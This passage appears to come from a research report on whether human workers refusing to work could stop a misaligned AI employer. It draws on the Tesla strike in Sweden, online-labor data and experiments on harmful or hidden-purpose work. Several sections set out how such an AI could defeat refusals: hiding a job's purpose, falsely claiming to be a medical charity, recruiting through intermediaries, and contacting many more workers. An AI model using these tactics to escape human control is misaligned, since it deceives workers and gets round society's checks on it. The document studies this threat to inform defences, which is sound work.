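Sweden's state mediators gave up in September 2025, after nearly two years. The union had already said it would consider something short of a collective agreement.

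The strikers' position then worsened. IF Metall had failed to report strike pay properly to the tax agency, so strikers counted as paying no tax and lost access to sick pay and parental leave. In April 2026 the union also began to require 40 hours of picket duty a week for strike pay. The number of active strikers in Stockholm fell from 21 at the start of the year to nine by mid-May, and one of those remaining said half the group had left in two weeks. Naylor's model of reputation predicts this sort of fall when joining a strike becomes more burdensome.

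As Krokene (2026) described in *Ny strategi fra IF Metall*, the union tried a new tactic in June, sending about 40 mechanics back to work with the intention of calling them out again later. This made sense against flown-in replacements, because Tesla could neither send them home for good nor rely on the mechanics who had returned. Tesla sent the returning mechanics home on full pay, saying they had been away so long that they needed retraining, so it was paying both them and their replacements while only the replacements worked.

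Tesla ended that expense by paying the strikers to resign. Individual strikers had taken such deals before, and the union had listed the risk in its plans. But in the summer of 2026, Tesla made offers on a large scale, beginning in Malmö. Petersson arranged for the other strikers to be told what had happened there, and he now suspects that the news led more of them to leave. B.T.'s *En knap tre år lang strejke mod Tesla i Sverige slutter* (2026) reports that Tesla paid about 80 people. On August 13, with no strikers left, IF Metall announced that all action against Tesla would end on August 19.

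The deals were confidential. If Tesla paid each of the 80 strikers $100,000, for example, the total would be $8 million, or about $200 for each of the 40,000 cars that Tesla says it delivered during the strike. Fourteen unions had spent almost three years building a blockade to support the strike, but because only 80 people were on strike, Tesla could remove the blockade for roughly that sum.

The buyouts may have been illegal. Mikael Hansson, a professor of private law, said in Dagens Arbete's *Tesla köpte ut strejkare* (2026) that they could violate the right to belong to a union. The people who took the money had little reason to sue, and Hansson said IF Metall would find it hard to sue if they did not want to.

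As of late 2026, Tesla has signed no collective agreement in Sweden. The electricity companies are free to connect the idle chargers, and the Supreme Court will probably hear the mail case in February or March 2027, long after the blockade ended. IF Metall's leader, Marie Nilsson, has acknowledged that Tesla improved some working conditions during the dispute. She also said that the union waited too long to start organizing the workforce after Tesla arrived in 2013, as Slørdal (2026) reported in *Tesla-streiken er over. Forbundsleder tar selvkritikk*.

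A buyout would do much less for an employer that needed the refusers' labor. Tesla could pay people to leave because it already had others doing their work. If 101 of the 300 repairers in the earlier example refused to work for an AI, paying them to resign would leave the AI just as short of repairers, and it would have to pay them to come back. Buyouts would help an AI employer mainly if dockers or electricians elsewhere had promised to keep refusing to work only as long as its own workers did.

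### Where refusal spread and where it stopped

Tesla recruited workers in 14 countries, and unions in four countries refused to do work for the company. Dockers in Denmark, Norway and Finland refused to handle Tesla's cars, while mechanics from the same three countries flew to Sweden to repair them.

The dockers belonged to unions that could lawfully order a blockade and had long worked together, while Tesla's mechanics outside Sweden mostly had no organization to ask them to stay at home. *Tesla versus national models* (Bender, Greer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has also resisted unions in Germany and the United States, for example by filling German works councils, which represent employees inside a firm, with candidates hostile to the union. Refusal spread quickly through existing ties between unions but hardly reached the people Tesla was recruiting.

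Sympathy action has beaten a foreign company in Sweden before. Toys "R" Us, the American toy retailer, signed an agreement in 1995 after a three-month strike that other unions supported, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla strike*. Bender thinks that a firm of Tesla's size with its production and suppliers in Sweden would have negotiated within weeks. Tesla makes its cars elsewhere, and Sweden is one modest market among many. Tesla also had a reason to spend more on resisting the strike than its Swedish business alone could justify, because signing there might have encouraged its other 127,000 or so employees to ask for the same. This behavior fits Chun and colleagues' model of a firm that fights to get rid of a union well.

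An AI employer might resemble either company. If it had a dozen data centers in a dozen countries and could shift its computing among them, a strike at one would matter about as much to it as Sweden did to Tesla. If it depended on a single chip factory, it would be like the firm Bender imagines.

The Swedish blockades also suggest that a point of control is strong when the employer has no other route. Cars could travel by lorry instead of ship, and license plates could be sent to a different address. But a charging station can't move to another country's grid, so its owner has to deal with the people who control the connection or do without it.

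Three other disputes are relevant, but this report only outlines them, without the court rulings or coverage figures needed to judge them properly. International seafarers' unions have long campaigned against flags of convenience, the practice of registering ships in countries with weak labor rules. Shipowners can hire crews of almost any nationality, which gives them a replacement pool close to the one imagined for an AI employer. The unions rely on port workers, who can delay a ship until its owner accepts an agreement on the crew's pay. Shipowners can't avoid the docks, as a carmaker can by using lorries, because a cargo ship has to enter a port to earn money. This pressure can work even if the crew are easy to replace, because it comes from the port workers.

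The Liverpool dockers, in dispute from 1995 to 1998, lost despite support from dockers in many foreign ports. To succeed, dockers abroad have to stop traffic that the employer cannot reroute, and keep it stopped for longer than the employer can wait. It is much easier for port workers to delay one ship until its owner signs a pay agreement than to hold up a company's trade for two years.

The content moderation dispute in Kenya involved work most like the online work an AI employer might buy. Moderators who reviewed posts for Meta organized against their conditions, and Meta's work then moved from one contractor to another. The text and images they review can be sent to any office with trained staff and a network connection, so moderators have no equivalent of the port. A court may be the nearest substitute if it can bind the client as well as the contractor. Otherwise, the client can change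 contractors and leave the workers with a claim against a company that no longer has the work.

### What a famous strike leaves out

The strike at Tesla drew attention because it was long and Musk was involved. Few articles cover strikes that end within a week or that employers avoid by signing an agreement. An agreement is the usual result in Sweden, where coverage in firms of that size is 98 percent, and Tesla is an extreme exception. We cannot estimate from one defeat how often an employer with workshops in many countries would win. The collapse of one union's strike after a tax error is also a poor guide to what a better-run strike would have achieved.

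Many reports called the Tesla strike the longest in Sweden in a century. But Dagens Arbete's *Teslakonflikten långt från längst* (2026) lists six longer strikes from archival records, including one by 98 road workers at Ingelstad that began in 1927 and lasted 2,436 days.

The case also doesn't show how much difference the replacements made. Tesla flew in foreign mechanics, but most of its local workforce stayed at work, and the company had a great deal of money and was unusually willing to lose some of it. Without the foreign mechanics, it might have closed a few workshops, sent customers to others and waited. The replacements never faced the much harder test of a strike by every Swedish mechanic.

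## Surveys and experiments with online workers in many countries

Tesla had to fly its replacement mechanics to Sweden, but an employer that wants text transcribed or images labeled can hire people in other countries without moving them. It can use online labor platforms, which are websites where clients buy single tasks or short contracts. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, published in 2023, estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do this kind of work. If an AI employer needed a million people and all 154 million could do the job, about 99.4 percent of them would have to refuse to keep it from filling the jobs. But far fewer than 154 million people can do any particular job well, and many of those counted may not be looking for work.

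### Who is in the pool

The lower figure comes from data scraped from platforms' websites and from measures of their traffic. It counts registered workers and, as the World Bank notes, leaves out China. The higher figure comes from a web survey in 17 countries and includes people who work online for only a few hours a week. About 132.5 million of the people in this higher estimate were "main" workers, who work online at least ten hours a week and earn a substantial share of their income from it.

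These workers live in both rich and poor countries. Low- and middle-income countries account for 40 percent of traffic to the platforms, according to Fast Company, and the World Bank estimates that about 46 million of the workers live in Latin America and the Caribbean.

In *The global gig economy* (2019), the geographers Mark Graham and Mohammad Amir Anwar describe a "planetary labour market" in which clients and workers can find each other almost anywhere without travel or visas. Its most important feature, in their view, is that it has far more workers than jobs. They counted profiles on Upwork, a large freelancing platform, on one day in October 2018.

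| Country | Profiles | Had worked at least an hour and earned at least $1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 581,717 | 23,845 | 4% |
| Philippines | 164,757 | 18,869 | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 56,644 | 2,924 | 5% |
| South Africa | 12,723 | 593 | 5% |

Worldwide, fewer than 7 percent of the people who signed up for Upwork had ever found a job there. During a refusal, a client would naturally turn to the rest. If every Filipino who had worked on Upwork refused a client's offer, the client could still write to more than 145,000 other Filipinos. Graham and Anwar warn that some people may have made a profile without meaning to look for work, so the real surplus of workers could be smaller. Some surplus probably still exists, though. *AI Is Contributing to the Gigification of Work*, a July 2026 opinion piece in Jacobin, describes Upwork freelancers who go months without a job.

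Far fewer workers are available when a client wants experience. Graham and Anwar found only 104 platform workers in South Africa who had completed 1,000 hours and earned $10,000. Suppose an employer needs 60 people in South Africa, perhaps because the work requires local knowledge. If the employer accepts any of the 12,723 registered workers, more than 99 percent of them would have to refuse before it fell short, but if it accepts only the 104 experienced ones, 45 refusals would be enough. An employer that doesn't need people in South Africa can look for experienced workers elsewhere.

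Location also matters more than the word "planetary" suggests, because language, internet access, local wages and national law still affect who gets which job. Platforms and their clients are also based in particular places, where governments can regulate them. Graham and Anwar mainly object that clients can search the whole world for workers, while each worker stays in one place and sees very little of the client. Among the 65 workers they interviewed in five African countries, a data entry worker in Kenya had spent more than a year on a project without knowing who the client was. She knew only her line manager in Uganda. Workers often found that the person who hired them was an intermediary.

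The largest part of this pool may be the part a misaligned AI would need least, because an AI able to threaten governments could presumably transcribe recordings and label images itself. It would need online workers mainly for jobs that require a human identity, local knowledge or a kind of judgment it lacked, and few of the millions of profiles would suit any one of those jobs.

### What happens when one client pays more

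An employer that runs short of willing workers can offer more money. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured how much this helps on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small tasks, often for a few cents each. Monopsony is an employer's power to hold down pay because few workers leave when it does. In the version published in 2020, they estimate that the labor supply elasticity facing a single client is about 0.1, so a client that raises pay by 10 percent gets only about 1 percent more labor.

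Part of the evidence comes from nearly 645,000 batches of tasks that appeared on the site between 2014 and 2017. Dube and colleagues timed how long each batch took to disappear, which shows how quickly workers accepted it. Better-paid batches took slightly longer to fill, perhaps because the work was harder, so the researchers trained software to predict each batch's pay and filling time from its title, description, size and other details. Batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted, but an extra 10 percent in pay shortened the wait by only about 0.8 percent.

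The software can still miss differences between tasks, so Dube and colleagues reanalyzed five experiments that randomly varied the pay offered to each worker.

| Task | Pay offered | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing passages in Tagalog | 10 to 25 cents | 0.23 |
| Checking pages of an 1850 slave census | 5 to 15 cents | 0.05 |
| Finding differences between pictures | 50 cents or $1.50 | 0.05 |
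| Judging a product review | 3 to 5 cents | 0.07 |
| Listing uses for a brick | Nothing to 25 cents | 0.11 |

In the first two experiments, people who had just finished a small task could do more of it for a bonus. The other three tested whether pay attracts people to start a task. Researchers posted a short survey asking workers whether they wanted to hear about future jobs, randomly divided those who said yes into groups, and showed each group the same new task at a different rate. No group could see the other groups' rates.

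Pay had little effect on whether people accepted a task. Of 600 people offered 3 cents to judge a review, 357 accepted, and of 600 offered 5 cents, 371 did. More than half of those offered nothing agreed to list uses for a brick. These people had already said they wanted more work, so they were probably more willing to accept than the average user of the site. Two of the three recruitment experiments were too small to rule out an elasticity of zero, but the results agree well with one another and with the much larger set of scraped tasks.

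With an elasticity of 0.1, the pay-premium formula implies that a client losing 10 percent of its workers to a refusal would have to pay 2.9 times the old rate to get the same amount of labor. If it lost half, it would have to pay 1,024 times the old rate, though I wouldn't take that figure seriously, since none of the experiments compared pay rates more than five times apart. Dube and colleagues estimate that workers receive less than 20 percent of the value of what they produce if clients make full use of their power over pay. A client could then pay five times as much without losing money, but at this elasticity that would make up for a refusal by only about 15 percent of workers.

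An AI employer that meets refusals need not raise pay if it has plenty of people left to ask, as in the example of the image labelers. *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, by Dube and colleagues, sets out a model in which a certain number of workers see each job and the share who accept depends on the pay. If 60 percent accept, roughly the share in the review experiment, a client that needs 300 workers must reach 500 people. If half of all workers refuse on principle, it must reach 1,000, and if nine in ten refuse, it must reach 5,000. Writing to the additional 4,500 people costs an AI agent almost nothing, provided it can wait for their answers.

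The elasticity for one client also doesn't measure how a whole market would respond. A client that raises its pay alone can draw workers away from other clients as well as bring in new ones. When all clients raise pay together, they can only bring in new workers, so economists usually expect a market to respond less than a single employer's workforce does. That makes a figure of 0.1 for one client surprisingly low. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers have trouble comparing jobs, which vary in length, interest and the chance that the client won't pay. Mechanical Turk did not let workers sort tasks by hourly pay.

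The usual comparison may reverse over time, because people who don't use the site won't notice a raise on one task that lasts a few days, whereas a lasting rise across a platform could attract newcomers for months. If an AI employer wanted a million online workers, news of its pay would spread, so it might get a better response than the experiments suggest. The experiments also involved harmless tasks. They measured how many more people will judge a review for 5 cents than for 3, not how many will drop an objection to an employer they consider dangerous.

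### Why freelancers talk but seldom strike

Hiring more people can defeat a refusal to work only if they don't all refuse together. In *Workers of the Internet unite?*, Wood, Lehdonvirta and Graham (2018) studied whether freelancers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa had begun to organize. They interviewed 107 workers in six countries in 2014 and 2015 and surveyed 658 more. Most did longer jobs, such as writing, programming and translation, rather than tasks lasting a few minutes.

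Fewer than 3 percent of workers whose main job was online work belonged to a union, and the interviews suggested that even these memberships came from other jobs. Only 22 percent wanted to organize a union or workers' association, while 44 percent did not. Many thought of themselves as freelancers or future business owners, and 94 percent wanted to be their own boss. Yet 71 percent were interested in working with others to raise their pay, and just 9 percent were not, so workers who didn't want a union weren't necessarily against acting together.

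The workers doubted that a collective refusal would work. Forty-three percent felt easy to replace, while 30 percent did not. Drawing on his own experience of the market, a translator in Kenya named Ayub told the researchers that if freelancers in Nairobi united and refused a rate of pay, clients would take the job to Nigeria, Gabon or the Philippines. Whether or not this belief is true, it can reduce participation, because people have little reason to give up pay for a refusal they expect to fail.

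Online work keeps workers apart. In the survey, 78 percent rarely or never met other online workers in person. Graham and Anwar describe a Kenyan researcher who worked close to 80 hours a week for an American phone dealer. She had never met one of her co-workers on the contract, though both had attended the same university in Nairobi. Workers who face a deadline that night and have no job for the following week will usually spend a spare hour bidding for work.

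Even so, workers started online groups without a union. In the survey by Wood and colleagues, 58 percent of workers were in touch with other online workers at least weekly by phone or internet. The largest group their interviewees named, a Facebook group for Kenyan transcribers, had 39,100 members. People used such groups to warn one another about scams and name clients who paid too little. Some also tried to discourage members from undercutting the usual price. A call to refuse a certain client could reach thousands of people in an afternoon through the same groups.

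However, a warning would mostly reach people in one country. The groups were divided by nationality and by occupation or platform, so a warning that spread among Kenyan transcribers might never reach transcribers in Manila. A worldwide refusal would need people who belonged to several groups and could carry the message between them, much as the Nordic transport unions did against Tesla.

Subcontracting gives some freelancers unusual influence. Those with strong ratings often win more work than they can do and pass the extra to newcomers they meet in the groups. An AI employer could use such a freelancer as a recruiter and might never need to contact the newcomers itself. But if the recruiter refused to work, the employer would lose the newcomers too, at least until it found another way to reach them.

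Wood and colleagues offered people $3 to take the survey, but invited only those with some record of paid work or client feedback. This excluded the far larger number who had registered but never found a job. Clients would approach these people first during a refusal to work, and they might find a first offer especially hard to turn down because they had no income from the platform yet.

### Turkopticon and the refusal of bad clients

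For more than a decade, workers on Mechanical Turk have been able to use Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on, to rate clients and check a client's record before accepting a task. This lets them avoid a client without joining a strike or knowing the other workers. If enough of them see a bad rating and choose other tasks, the client has trouble getting its work done.

An experiment by Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2015), cited by Wood and colleagues, suggests that clients with poor reputations waited longer for workers. The add-on had only 7,000 users after four years but about 35,000 after eight, on a site with more than 500,000 registered workers. Far fewer than 500,000 were active, so the add-on's users may have done much more than 7 percent of the work. Campaigns that asked for more effort got less support. About 30 workers joined a letter-writing campaign to Amazon's chief executive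 over pay and conditions.

If 7 percent of workers avoid a client and the rest behave as before, its tasks take about 8 percent longer to fill, which delays the work but doesn't stop it. A client can also start again under a new name if the platform lets it. The bigger weakness for stopping an AI employer is that workers rate what they can observe, such as pay and fairness. An AI that paid well and on time would probably earn excellent ratings. The tool would help only if someone had learned what the work was for and the ratings included a warning about it.

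### Disputes among people who train AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, workers of this kind disputed their treatment by firms that supply human labor to AI companies. In November 2025, Mercor, which recruits contractors to train AI models, ended a project called Musen and told its thousands of workers that the project's scope had changed. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor soon offered them places on a similar project at $16 an hour, down from $21.

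Some took the offer, so the company replaced its workforce partly with the same people at lower pay. One worker told Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, that "we needed to have the guaranteed income, even if it's demoralizing." If these contractors responded to pay as people on Mechanical Turk do, a cut from $21 to $16 would have reduced the labor they offered by only about 3 percent. Hourly contracts differ greatly from five-cent tasks, so the true loss may have been larger.

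Another Mercor contractor, the automotive journalist Peter Valdes-Dapena, lost his job in 2024 and later critiqued news articles written by AI. According to Futurism, he said that he had not invented AI and that it would not stop if he quit. He was surely right about the effect of quitting alone, because Mercor had hired tens of thousands of contractors in a year. By Olson's argument, each of them could reason the same way, even if they would all prefer that the work stopped.

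At GlobalLogic, whose staff rated answers from Google's AI, workers began by comparing their pay. Early in 2025 a team leader named Levario circulated a union survey on pay and benefits. Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced, pay complaint alleges* (2025) reports that the company then introduced a new policy on "social spaces," its internal chat areas, and that a labor complaint accused it of illegally silencing workers. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, cites news reports from September that GlobalLogic had fired workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. The Facebook groups in Kenya and the Philippines have an advantage over internal chat areas, because an employer can close a chat area it owns.

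Some platform workers lose access to work before any collective dispute begins. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who spent about three days comparing AI answers on Outlier, a platform run by the data-labeling company Scale AI, and earned $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged breach of its policies, paid nothing, and gave no proper explanation when the worker asked for one. The worker had good reason to refuse further work, but refusing could not put pressure on a platform that had already closed the account.

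The clearest strikes took place in an office at Covalen, a Dublin contractor that moderates content and trains AI for Meta. The moderators in Kenya also worked for Meta through other firms. Covalen's workers could meet one another and had a union, although the company did not recognize it. In November 2025, Covalen announced 420 job losses and later reduced that number after moving about 100 people to other work, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of 'bargain basement' consultation on redundancies* (2026). Workers struck in December and January over severance pay and union recognition.

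The Communications Workers' Union's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026) explains that the company was offering only the legal minimum of two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone with three years' service would get at most €4,200.

In April 2026, Covalen put about 700 more jobs at risk. The workers struck again in May, picketed Covalen's office and protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters. The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* reports that more than 300 belonged to the union, and Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) puts the Dublin workforce at about 2,000. So about 15 percent had joined, even though organizing was comparatively easy there.

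Covalen had little need to replace workers during strikes of a day or two, because it was cutting the jobs anyway. Meta had announced in March that it would use advanced AI to rely less on outside suppliers for content moderation (RTÉ, *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*). Most of the planned cuts were apparently in an AI project (RTÉ, *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts*). The strikers were bargaining over the terms of their departure, and Meta needed people for part of their work only until its software could do it.

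## Experiments on work whose purpose is hidden or harmful

Covalen's moderators and the journalist who critiqued articles for Mercor knew roughly what their work was for. An AI employer might instead give its contractors no reason for a job, admit that the job does harm and pay extra, or leave them with a suspicion they would rather not check. Researchers have tested all three situations in experiments, though with small sums and mostly small harms.

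### When the client gives no reason

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to mark objects in images. They thanked one group and told it that it was marking tumor cells to help medical researchers. They told a second group nothing about the purpose. They gave a third group no explanation either, and told it that they would throw its work away. Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and nobody knew that the job was an experiment.

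| What workers heard | Marked at least one image | Marked five or more | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work helps medical researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | $1.34 |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | $1.41 |
| The client will discard the work | 72.3% | 34.3% | $1.49 |

For each person recruited, the group that wasn't told the purpose marked about 19 percent fewer images than the group that knew it was medical. Its participation rate was about 4 percentage points lower, a larger difference than the 2 points that Dube and colleagues gained by raising the pay for judging a review from 3 cents to 5, although the tasks and workers were different. Still, three quarters of the uninformed workers did the job for a stranger who gave no reason, and nearly as large a share of those who knew their work would be thrown away did it too. Workers in this last group were also less careful,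 and the share of cells they found was about 7 percentage points lower on the stricter measure of accuracy.

Americans and Indians responded to the explanations in much the same way, so the experiment gives no sign that workers in a poorer country care less about what a job is for. But it compared useful work with pointless work, which doesn't hurt anyone.

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) varied what workers knew about the employer rather than the task. According to Columbia Business School, the two experiments ran on Mechanical Turk and on Elance, a site for freelance professionals, and workers named the lowest pay they would accept. In the first, a message about the employer's social responsibility lowered the average request only marginally, though it had a clear effect on the best performers. In the second, workers who had learned of the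 employer's social responsibility asked for 44 percent less. At that rate, a client who said nothing about it would have to offer about 79 percent more than one who did.

Much of this seemingly heavy price for anonymity may reflect workers' distrust of the employer. Burbano told Columbia Business School that even purely self-interested people prefer responsible employers, since an employer that treats the community well seems more likely to treat its workers well. An AI employer could offer similar reassurance by paying in advance. It could also claim to be a medical charity, since the claim costs nothing to make and an online worker has little means of checking it.

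### The price of work that people think harmful

Adam Smith thought opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on their profession. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether work that people consider immoral also pays more. They asked students and a broader sample of Swiss residents to rate how moral or immoral different industries were, then compared the ratings with wages. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than another paid 7 to 15 percent more, depending on which industries they included and who rated them, after allowing for differences such as workers' age and experience. Other unpleasant features of these industries could explain part of the gap.

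A laboratory experiment in Zurich created a labor market in which 240 participants competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client outside the laboratory, who had to pick one of ten options. Each of nine options earned the client a Swiss franc and added one child's malaria treatment to a donation to UNICEF. The tenth earned the client nothing and removed one treatment from the donation. The job in some markets was to recommend one of the nine good options, while in the others it was to recommend the tenth, on a form falsely stating that it would save the most children.

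Almost everyone offered to give honest advice in every round. When the job was to lie, people declined to name a price about 30 percent of the time, although they could have asked for as much as 50 francs. About one in six never offered to do it. Lying paid an average of 2.58 francs more per round than honest advice, which paid close to 2.90 francs, and the gap grew over time as people watched others earn the higher wage.

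Schneider and colleagues had already tested whether each participant would lie for money at someone else's expense. Those who lied offered to do the dishonest job 91 percent of the time, and the rest 62 percent. An employer offering harmful work therefore tends to get the people who mind causing harm least. This suits the employer at first, but it becomes a problem when the employer has to rely on them, because they have shown that they will cheat for a few francs.

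The model behind the study helps explain why the premium in real industries is modest. A worker accepts a job if

*w* ≥ *u* + *c* + θ*M*,

where *w* is the pay, *u* is what the worker could gain elsewhere, *c* is the effort, *M* is how immoral the job seems, and θ is how much this worker minds. Suppose that *u* + *c* is $20 an hour for everyone and that θ*M* is spread evenly from zero to $100. An employer that needs 5 percent of these people can hire them at $25, because it needs only those who hardly mind. One that needs half of them must pay $70. Tobacco companies tell their shareholders that their image makes recruitment difficult, but they need only a small part of the workforce, and they go on making cigarettes.

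If nobody knows what the job is for, *M* is zero and everyone in the example will work for $20. Secrecy saves the small employer $5 an hour per worker and the large one $50. An AI employer that needed a large share of the workers in a scarce trade would have to hide its purpose from the most people, but would also gain the most by doing so.

### Refusing when someone else will do it

In the UNICEF experiment, refusing might prevent some harm because the job could go unfilled. Workers can't expect that when their employer has a huge pool of replacements. The Kenyan translator and the journalist at Mercor both doubted that their refusal would change anything.

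Schneider and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 354 participants, in which refusing could not change the number of harmful jobs. Each market had exactly four such jobs per round, and simulated workers filled any that participants didn't take. The harmful version required workers to send Americans a false statement about gun deaths among children. Workers also had to move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which few participants considered ethical. People who had lied in the earlier test offered to do this work 97 percent of the time, while the others offered 79 percent of the time. In versions where the work was neutral or did good, the two groups behaved alike. One participant asked to leave, giving up substantial earnings, despite knowing the final donations would stay the same.

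So some people refuse because they don't want to take part, whatever happens next. That is good news for anyone organizing a refusal among workers who feel easy to replace. But the experiment guaranteed by design that every job got a worker, and the premium was only about half a franc. Personal reluctance of this strength raised the employer's costs but didn't stop any of the work.

Workers who took the harmful job could pay 0.2 francs to reduce the damage, and about 34 percent did. In the version that did good, only 17 percent paid that amount to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the higher wage made people more generous, or that people were making up for having accepted the job. Contractors hired by an AI employer might also do less than the job requires, if it gives them enough discretion.

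### Choosing not to find out

A contractor who suspects something can ask questions, search for the client's name, or leave the matter alone. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave people an easy way to avoid learning whether their choice would hurt someone. In the basic version, one person chose between taking $6, which left a stranger with $1, and taking $5, which gave the stranger $5 as well. The fair option was the choice of 74 percent. In another version, the stranger's two payments had an even chance of being swapped, so taking $6 might hurt nobody. The chooser could click a button to find out, at no charge.

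*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 percent of participants chose not to click, and 86 percent of these people took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that taking the $6 would leave the stranger with less, only 25 percent took it. Overall, when the two sides' interests conflicted, the share making the fair choice fell from 74 percent to 37 percent.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether the small effort of clicking could explain the result. Participants opened one of two folders, which made looking and not looking equally easy, and 53 percent still chose not to look. The sample was only 54 students, half of whom made no decisions. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) provides much better evidence. It combined 14 studies and found that 45 percent of 3,332 participants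 avoided the information.

The share of people who stayed ignorant varied from 16 percent in one study to 73 percent in another. Time pressure made people more likely to stay ignorant. Some work in Norway and some donation experiments found no effect. Grossman and Hua add that inattention may account for a sizable part of the ignorance. People who never thought to ask about an AI employer may refuse as soon as a warning arrives, but those who want an excuse will try not to read it.

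The layout of the screen also affected how many people stayed ignorant. Far fewer did when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. An online labor platform could therefore change many decisions by showing the client's name and purpose beside every offer, if the platform had accurate information.

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tried a version in which several people chose at once and the stranger lost out only if all of them were selfish. More of them were selfish than when one person chose alone. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, argue that this has more to do with shared responsibility and little to do with missing information. A job split among contractors with no spares is similar, because any one of them could stop it by refusing. The splitting formula treats each contractor's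 chance of refusing as fixed, but this experiment suggests it may fall when people know others share the work.

### Workers who did not know the employer

In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's part in Project Maven, a US military program that used AI to analyze drone footage. A few resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used online workers, hired through the crowdsourcing company Figure Eight, to label images for the project. Nobody had told them what the labels were for, and some workers on the site earned as little as $1 an hour.

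Google's engineers protested when they knew about the project, while the labelers worked on it without knowing what it was. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers had good salaries and could easily find other jobs, whereas a labeler who objected might have needed the money. The protest drove Google out of the program, which continued with other contractors.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, reported in 2025 that Russia had taken a "gig economy" approach to sabotage in Europe, recruiting people from third countries online. German security agencies warned the same year about "disposable agents." Foreign services find these people on social media, pay them small sums, and may never tell them who they are working for.

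A person who agrees to set fire to a warehouse knows it is a crime, even without knowing who the employer is. In such cases money overcame the objection, and secrecy mainly protected the employer. The police have arrested many recruits, while the people who paid them have usually stayed out of reach abroad. The institute also found that recruits were often badly trained, which made their operations likely to fail or attract attention. Arrests probably make the method look less effective than it is, because investigators learn less about the operations that succeed. Even so, an employer that needed a power grid to run without interruption could not accept workers this badly trained.

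### What a contractor is liable for

The law protects people who further a crime without knowing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains the English rule on the "innocent agent," a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime. In an old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. A contractor who unknowingly did one harmless-looking part of a crime would have the same defense as the wife.

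Normally the planner is liable for the crime instead. But the law does not treat an AI as a person or as capable of criminal intent, so if no human planned the crime, there may be nobody to convict.

The contractor's protection depends on real ignorance. People who suspect a crime and deliberately avoid asking may be guilty through willful ignorance, so the law gives contractors a reason to look for the kind of information that many of Dana, Weber and Kuang's participants chose not to see. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also warns that when nobody can trace the user behind an AI agent, the police may be able to identify only its contractors, which creates a strong incentive to find a way to blame them. It proposes holding contractors liable without proof of intent, known as strict liability, where the risk is common knowledge.

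Such a rule might deter people from taking anonymous errands once everyone knew that a dangerous AI was hiring. It would do little to stop ordinary upkeep. Replacing a pump or labeling a photograph is not a crime, so neither the innocent-agent rule nor its limits would deter a contractor from doing such work for an unknown client.

### How secrecy can fail

Workers sometimes guess a task's purpose from the material. Chandler and Kapelner said nothing about medicine to some workers, but one of them assumed that the "objects of interest" were cells, and another suggested that the client try similar tasks in pathology. Someone who types numbers into a form, like the Kenyan data entry worker, has fewer clues.

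People learn more when they work at a physical site. The men recruited for the Newark foundry in 1881 discovered the strike when they arrived. Workers on site can see the building, the deliveries and the other workers, and can talk to the neighbors. But they can't tell who controls a site just by seeing it, so an electrician at a data center might notice nothing unusual about the owner.

Secrecy also gets harder to keep as the workforce grows. If each contractor has a half-percent chance of finding out the purpose and telling others, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent with 30 contractors, 78 percent with 300, and over 99 percent with 1,000. The half percent is only an illustration, but at any plausible rate the chance of exposure rises quickly as contractors are added. Exposure may not end the work, because the news still has to reach the other contractors, and freelancers'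 online groups are mostly divided by country.

How people would act after hearing the news is much less certain. In the UNICEF experiment, someone who refused in every round gave up perhaps 45 francs, and refusing to work even for 50 francs a round cost little because the market never paid close to that. The harm was also small, at about one franc's worth of malaria treatment for each client who took the bad advice. An AI employer could offer a year's income, and it could threaten everyone alive. The pay and the harm would both be far larger, and these experiments can't show which increase would matter more to a worker. Chandler and Kapelner did not expect their results to carry over to long-term employment.

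If the public knew that a misaligned AI was hiring, every anonymous offer would be suspicious, and contractors would have to decide whether to check it. Suppose they behaved like the people in the button experiment, so that 74 percent refused when they knew of the harm but only 37 percent refused when they could avoid knowing. An employer that needed half of the people able to do a job would fail in the first case and succeed in the second.

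The laboratory experiments also differ from work for a misaligned AI because their harm always fell on people other than the participants. A misaligned AI would endanger its own contractors and their families, which gives even selfish people a reason to refuse, though it may be a weak one given Olson's argument.

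## Observations of AI systems that hire and manage people

The clients in those experiments were human researchers. Since February 2026, AI agents have also hired people, mostly for errands, and in April one began running a shop with human staff. These agents hired people for harmless purposes, such as making deliveries or earning a profit, so the cases provide little evidence of how people would respond to an AI they feared. They are still the most direct evidence of how many people answer when an AI offers work and how well an AI manages the people it hires.

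### How an agent hires someone through RentAHuman

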